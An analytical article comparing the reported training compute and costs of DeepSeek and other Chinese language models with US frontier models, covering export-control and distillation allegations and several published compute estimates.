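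A company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them, so owning extra chips would not make the hours stated for DeepSeek-V3 false. If DeepSeek had secretly used H100s instead of H800s, readers could not detect it from the arithmetic, because the two chips have the same peak speed.

The arithmetic gives a minimum for the GPU hours but no firm maximum. If V3's pre-training had taken twice as many GPU hours as DeepSeek reported, the true utilisation would have been about 17%, but the reported hours would still have implied a believable 35%. Even then, pre-training would have cost only about $11 million at $2 per GPU hour.

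A hidden cost of $100 million for V3's final run is much harder to believe. At $2 an hour, that would pay for 50 million GPU-hours. Given V3's public size, DeepSeek could have used that many hours only by running the chips at less than 2% of their peak on the stated number of tokens, or by training at the stated efficiency on about 280 trillion tokens, roughly eight times what Meituan reports for LongCat 2.0. The final run is therefore very unlikely to have cost anything close to $100 million.

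Before V4's release, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters, in a story carried by Deccan Herald, that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwells, Nvidia's generation of chips after Hopper. The US does not allow Nvidia to ship Blackwells to China. The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and that the US expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of them, but wouldn't say how the government knew this. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* adds that the official expected DeepSeek to claim publicly that it had used Huawei's chips.

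Accounts published after V4's release conflict over which chips DeepSeek used to train it. ChinaTalk writes that DeepSeek still used Nvidia chips, while Tom's Hardware writes that it used Huawei's Ascend chips. Both could be partly right if DeepSeek used different chips for different stages of training.

DeepSeek states no chip-hours for V4-Pro, so the matter can't be settled by arithmetic. The actual total could be far from the 7.9 million H800 hours estimated earlier, and the actual cost could be far from its estimate too. If DeepSeek did obtain Blackwells in breach of export controls, an ordinary rental price would also be a poor guide to what it paid.

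### Distillation and outside help

DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from an early R1-series model, which it developed as a separate project. It has not said what that model cost. If the model took as many GPU hours as R1's later training, including it would raise V3's total by about 5%, or $0.3 million.

The allegations that DeepSeek used other companies' models are more serious. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. SemiAnalysis also thought that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. Lambert points out that this is hard to prove for V3 because the web by then held so much ChatGPT text that a lab could collect it unintentionally, and it was difficult to filter out.

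In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. These add up to more than 186 million, excluding any by Zhipu, which Anthropic also accused.

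Anthropic identified the labs from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, which outsiders can't inspect. It also competes with these labs and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. In February it argued that the labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Neither disclosure shows that Claude's outputs went into V3 or R1, and the large DeepSeek count dates from a year and a half after both releases.

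Distillation on this scale would replace little pre-training. If an exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 0.8 trillion tokens, or 2% of the 36 trillion it reported for Qwen3. But a model can learn far more from a strong model's worked solution than from an ordinary web page of the same length. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected. A lab would save mainly on post-training, data creation and experiments, so it could report its final GPU-hours accurately even if part of the model's quality came from someone else's spending.

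Labs behind the leaders may need less research for each final run. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the three companies they studied. MiniMax's higher final-run share fits the idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's when Hailuo is excluded. They consider the evidence inconclusive.

The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab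 of distilling models*).

China's Ministry of Commerce answered on the companies' behalf, calling the accusations baseless and saying that many US companies have distilled Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). Its statement came before Anthropic's September report, so it does not address the newer counts.

Nvidia's staff also helped DeepSeek achieve major gains in training efficiency, according to a letter that John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, sent to the US commerce secretary in January 2026 (House Select Committee on China, 2026). As evidence, the letter quotes records the committee had obtained from Nvidia, in which the company credits an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and gives the figure of 2.788 million H800 hours.

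The records are weaker confirmation of that figure than they seem, because the phrase about co-design and the sentence giving the hours both appear in DeepSeek's own V3 report, and Nvidia's staff may have been quoting it. Moolenaar was also arguing for stricter limits on chip sales to China. Even so, Nvidia's help could well have lowered the number of hours V3 needed, though the letter doesn't give a number for the hours saved. DeepSeek's $5.576 million also excludes the time of Nvidia's engineers. The letter describes the help as the standard support Nvidia gives a commercial partner, so US developers' figures may leave out similar help.

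## How the figures compare with US frontier models

Comparing the training costs of a Chinese model and an American one is fair only if four conditions hold. The two figures should measure the same quantity, whether GPU-hours, FLOP or dollars at the same price per GPU-hour. They should have the same scope, such as a final training run or a yearly budget. The models should date from about the same time, because training gets cheaper every year. They should also be about equally capable, since any lab can train a weak model cheaply.

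V3's $5.6 million is most often compared with the total budget of a US lab. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 900 times V3's figure. The two figures are from the same year, but they cover different things. V3's figure is the cost of one run at an assumed rate, while OpenAI's covers a year's spending on many models, so there is no single capability to compare with V3's. Lambert's estimate of DeepSeek's own yearly costs, about $500 million, is a better match, although it includes staff. OpenAI's spending was roughly 10 times that amount.

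### US models with stated hours

Meta and OpenAI have both stated GPU-hours for models whose weights they released. Hours on the H100 and H800 are comparable, and the last column applies DeepSeek's figure of $2 per GPU-hour to every model.

| Model | Release | Stated hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 30.8 million | $62 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
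| DeepSeek-R1, including V3 | Jan 2025 | 2.9 million | $5.9 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |

Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many GPU hours to train as DeepSeek-V3, mostly because it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 37 billion. The comparison is good evidence that a mixture-of-experts design saves compute. It is much weaker evidence of a general difference between US and Chinese labs, because US labs can use the same design.

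OpenAI did so with gpt-oss-120b, which is a closer match for R1. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gpt-oss-120b scores 139.6 and R1 scores 139.3. OpenAI's model took 28% fewer hours, but it came out more than six months later, when better methods should have cut the hours by more than that. OpenAI may also have accepted extra training to get a smaller model, since smaller models are cheaper to run. Going by its name, gpt-oss-120b has 120 billion parameters, against 671 billion for R1.

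The amount of computation behind those 2.1 million hours is less certain. Epoch AI puts it at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 648 trillion FLOP per second

That is 66% of an H100's 16-bit peak, or 33% of its 8-bit peak, and nearly twice what DeepSeek achieved. Either OpenAI did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic or the estimate is too high. At V3's speed, the same hours would yield only 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

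These hours show that a US lab could train an R1-class model for a few million dollars of chip time by mid-2025, but not what OpenAI's best model cost. GPT-5, released two days after gpt-oss-120b, scores 150 on the same index, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it used 13 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120b.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Companies that keep their models' weights private seldom report GPU hours, so comparisons with the leading US models depend on hints and outside estimates. The most useful hint is in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". He accepted DeepSeek's figure for V3 and disputed only the conclusions people drew from it.

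He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so an equally good model should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, and put the difference at about a factor of two in training cost. Together the two factors come to about eight, so V3 could cost an eighth as much as Sonnet and still be on the trend. He praised DeepSeek's engineering, but called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

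Many investors thought otherwise, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in the week after R1's release. If V3 really broke the trend, it should have cost much less than the trend predicts for a model of its date and quality. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), later estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Over nine months, that comes to

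6^(9/12) ≈ 3.8

so a model nine months newer should need nearly four times less compute for the same result. The table applies this to three possible readings of "a few tens of millions".

| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Predicted cost of an equal model nine months later | Predicted cost if the newer model is weaker by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $5.2 million | $2.6 million |
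| $30 million | $7.8 million | $3.9 million |
| $50 million | $13.0 million | $6.5 million |

V3's $5.6 million falls within the range of these predictions. V3 cost a bit less than half of what the trend predicted in the case most favourable to DeepSeek, and about twice what it predicted in the least favourable case. Neither would be as large a departure from the trend as the market reaction suggested.

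Amodei's factor of two is the weakest part of the argument. He ran a competitor, he was arguing for export controls, and he relied partly on internal tests. On Epoch AI's index, the version of V3 that DeepSeek released in March 2025 scores 136.5, compared with 130 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 134.1 for its October 2024 update. DeepSeek had improved V3 by then, so the scores are not conclusive evidence about the December version, but they don't suggest that it was far behind. If the factor of two is dropped and Amodei's fourfold rate is kept, V3 would have cost between 1.3 and 3.2 times less than predicted. That would make DeepSeek's training unusually efficient, but within the range of improvements that he says labs find from time to time.

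The result is very different with Llama as the starting point. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, and a trend of sixfold a year predicts that training cost would fall by a factor of about 2.1 in that time. It actually fell by a factor of about 11, so V3 beat the trend fivefold even if the two models were only equally good. People who compared DeepSeek with Meta therefore had reason to be astonished. But Llama's dense design made it expensive for its time, and the cost trend for leading models is better measured from the cheaper of two leading models.

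### Estimates for closed models

Epoch AI also estimates training compute for some closed models and states its confidence in each estimate.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 141.6 |
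| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |

R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet seem well suited to comparison because both are reasoning models, they came out five weeks apart, and their scores are close. Their estimated compute differs by a factor of eight. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That is roughly three to eight times the $5.9 million for R1 and V3 together, so the gap in cost may be somewhat smaller than the gap in estimated compute.

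Release dates are misleading here, however. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic published in December 2026, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, 0.279. Anthropic probably built all three on one pre-trained model, or on very similar ones. If so, most of the compute in Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used in early 2024, and nine months of progress would account for nearly half of the eightfold gap (about two-thirds on a logarithmic scale). The condition about dates should apply to when a lab trained a model, which outsiders often don't know.

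Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model. The tenfold difference depends on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's loss figures for GPT-4o and o1 are nearly identical, at 0.904, which supports the first assumption. The second is harder to judge. R1's extra training was only about 5% of its total hours, but OpenAI was developing the method for the first time and may have needed a larger share.

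GPT-4o came out seven months before V3, and the trend predicts an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times over that period. DeepSeek would then have been 3.5 times more efficient than predicted. That advantage would disappear if the estimate for o1 were 3.5 times too high, which is quite possible because the estimate is a guess about a closed model.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. The 10²⁶ figure covers both pre-training and post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification from Anthropic. Kaplan attributed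 most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

At least one outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, revised his numbers at once in a reply to that post. He had thought that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic. He now guesses that they took about half as much chip time as he had thought, partly because Anthropic may have used 16-bit arithmetic. The two formats run at different speeds, so models with equal FLOP totals can differ twofold in GPU-hours.

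The compute gap between Chinese models and the Claude models under the 10²⁶ FLOP limit is smaller than many people had assumed. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about a tenth of that limit, and the much less certain one for Kimi K3 is more than a fifth. These Claude models therefore used at most about ten times V4-Pro's compute and five times K3's. Some of the multiples would be lower still, because Anthropic says many of its models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

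The same caution applies to older comparisons. If Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were double the true value, the gap between Sonnet and V3 would fall from eightfold to fourfold, almost exactly the gap expected from the trend over nine months. Kaplan's statement is about 2026 models, so applying it to 2024 models is an inference.

The statement covers only "most" models, so the largest could be above the limit, and Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded 10²⁶. Anthropic gave no figure for any single model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other US companies, so the limit can't be applied to them. Grok 4's estimated compute is nearly eight times GPT-5's, yet it scored lower, so there is no single cost for a US frontier model.

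Anthropic had a reason to stress how little compute its models need, because it made the disclosure while arguing that regulators should lower a legal threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. But it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers, so the claim doesn't obviously serve its commercial interest.

### Companies and countries

Companies differ more in total compute than these final runs suggest. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, which took Anthropic's figures from press reports. Those figures cover all of 2025, while MiniMax's cover nine months and Zhipu's six, according to ZeroHedge's *Compute Costs More Than Talent in AI* (2026), a summary of the same data. If Epoch AI did not adjust for the different periods, full-year figures could at most double the Chinese total at a steady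 rate of spending, and Anthropic would still have spent more than five times as much.

Compute spending also includes the chips that serve customers, and Anthropic has many more customers, so the gap in research compute may be smaller. Total spending has grown quickly since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

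Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) puts China's AI buildout at 15–20% of the US level. Rhodium expects 13 large Chinese companies to invest $139 billion in 2026, compared with about $800 billion of data centre investment in the US. These figures cover capital spending on chips and buildings that last for years and mostly don't go into training any particular model. They also exclude some of the computing power available to Chinese labs, which can rent chips in other countries.

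A more specific claim about training costs spread in July 2026. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, wrote that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as "comparable overseas systems", and attributed the figure to the bank UBS. An earlier report, 金融界's *瑞银：中国头部模型训练成本约为海外龙头1/10* (2026), traces it to a remark by the UBS analyst Xiong Wei at a media briefing. The earlier report names no models, gives no method, and doesn't say whether "training cost" means a final run or all the research behind it. It compares Chinese models with the overseas *leaders*, and mentions comparable models only when discussing prices. The English article therefore implies that the Chinese and overseas models have similar capabilities, while the Chinese report does not.

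A Chinese model's final training run could cost a tenth as much as a US model's, but this is far from generally true. The ratio fits V4-Pro against a US model that used 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming equal efficiency and hourly prices. On the same assumptions, Kimi K3 would cost more than a fifth as much as that US model, but less than a tenth as much as one that used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. 智通财经's *瑞银：中国AI模型竞争格局演变 海外拓展有助进一步变现* (2026) reports that UBS also rated the shares of MiniMax and Zhipu a "buy", which is another reason to see the calculation before relying on the ratio.

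Chinese models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from the spending gap. From 2023 to the end of 2025, they trailed the best US models by an average of 7 months on Epoch AI's index, with a range of 4 to 14. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that on cybersecurity tasks alone, the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed models.

At sixfold a year, a lag of seven months corresponds to a compute gap of about 2.8 times, and a lag of 4 to 14 months to a gap of 1.8 to 8 times. The conversion is rough, and MiniMax and Zhipu are not the whole Chinese industry, but the typical lag is clearly smaller than a tenfold gap in compute would produce on its own. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably makes up for part of the difference. It doubts that Chinese labs gain much by inventing or copying methods, because US labs can also do both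 and have more compute for testing.
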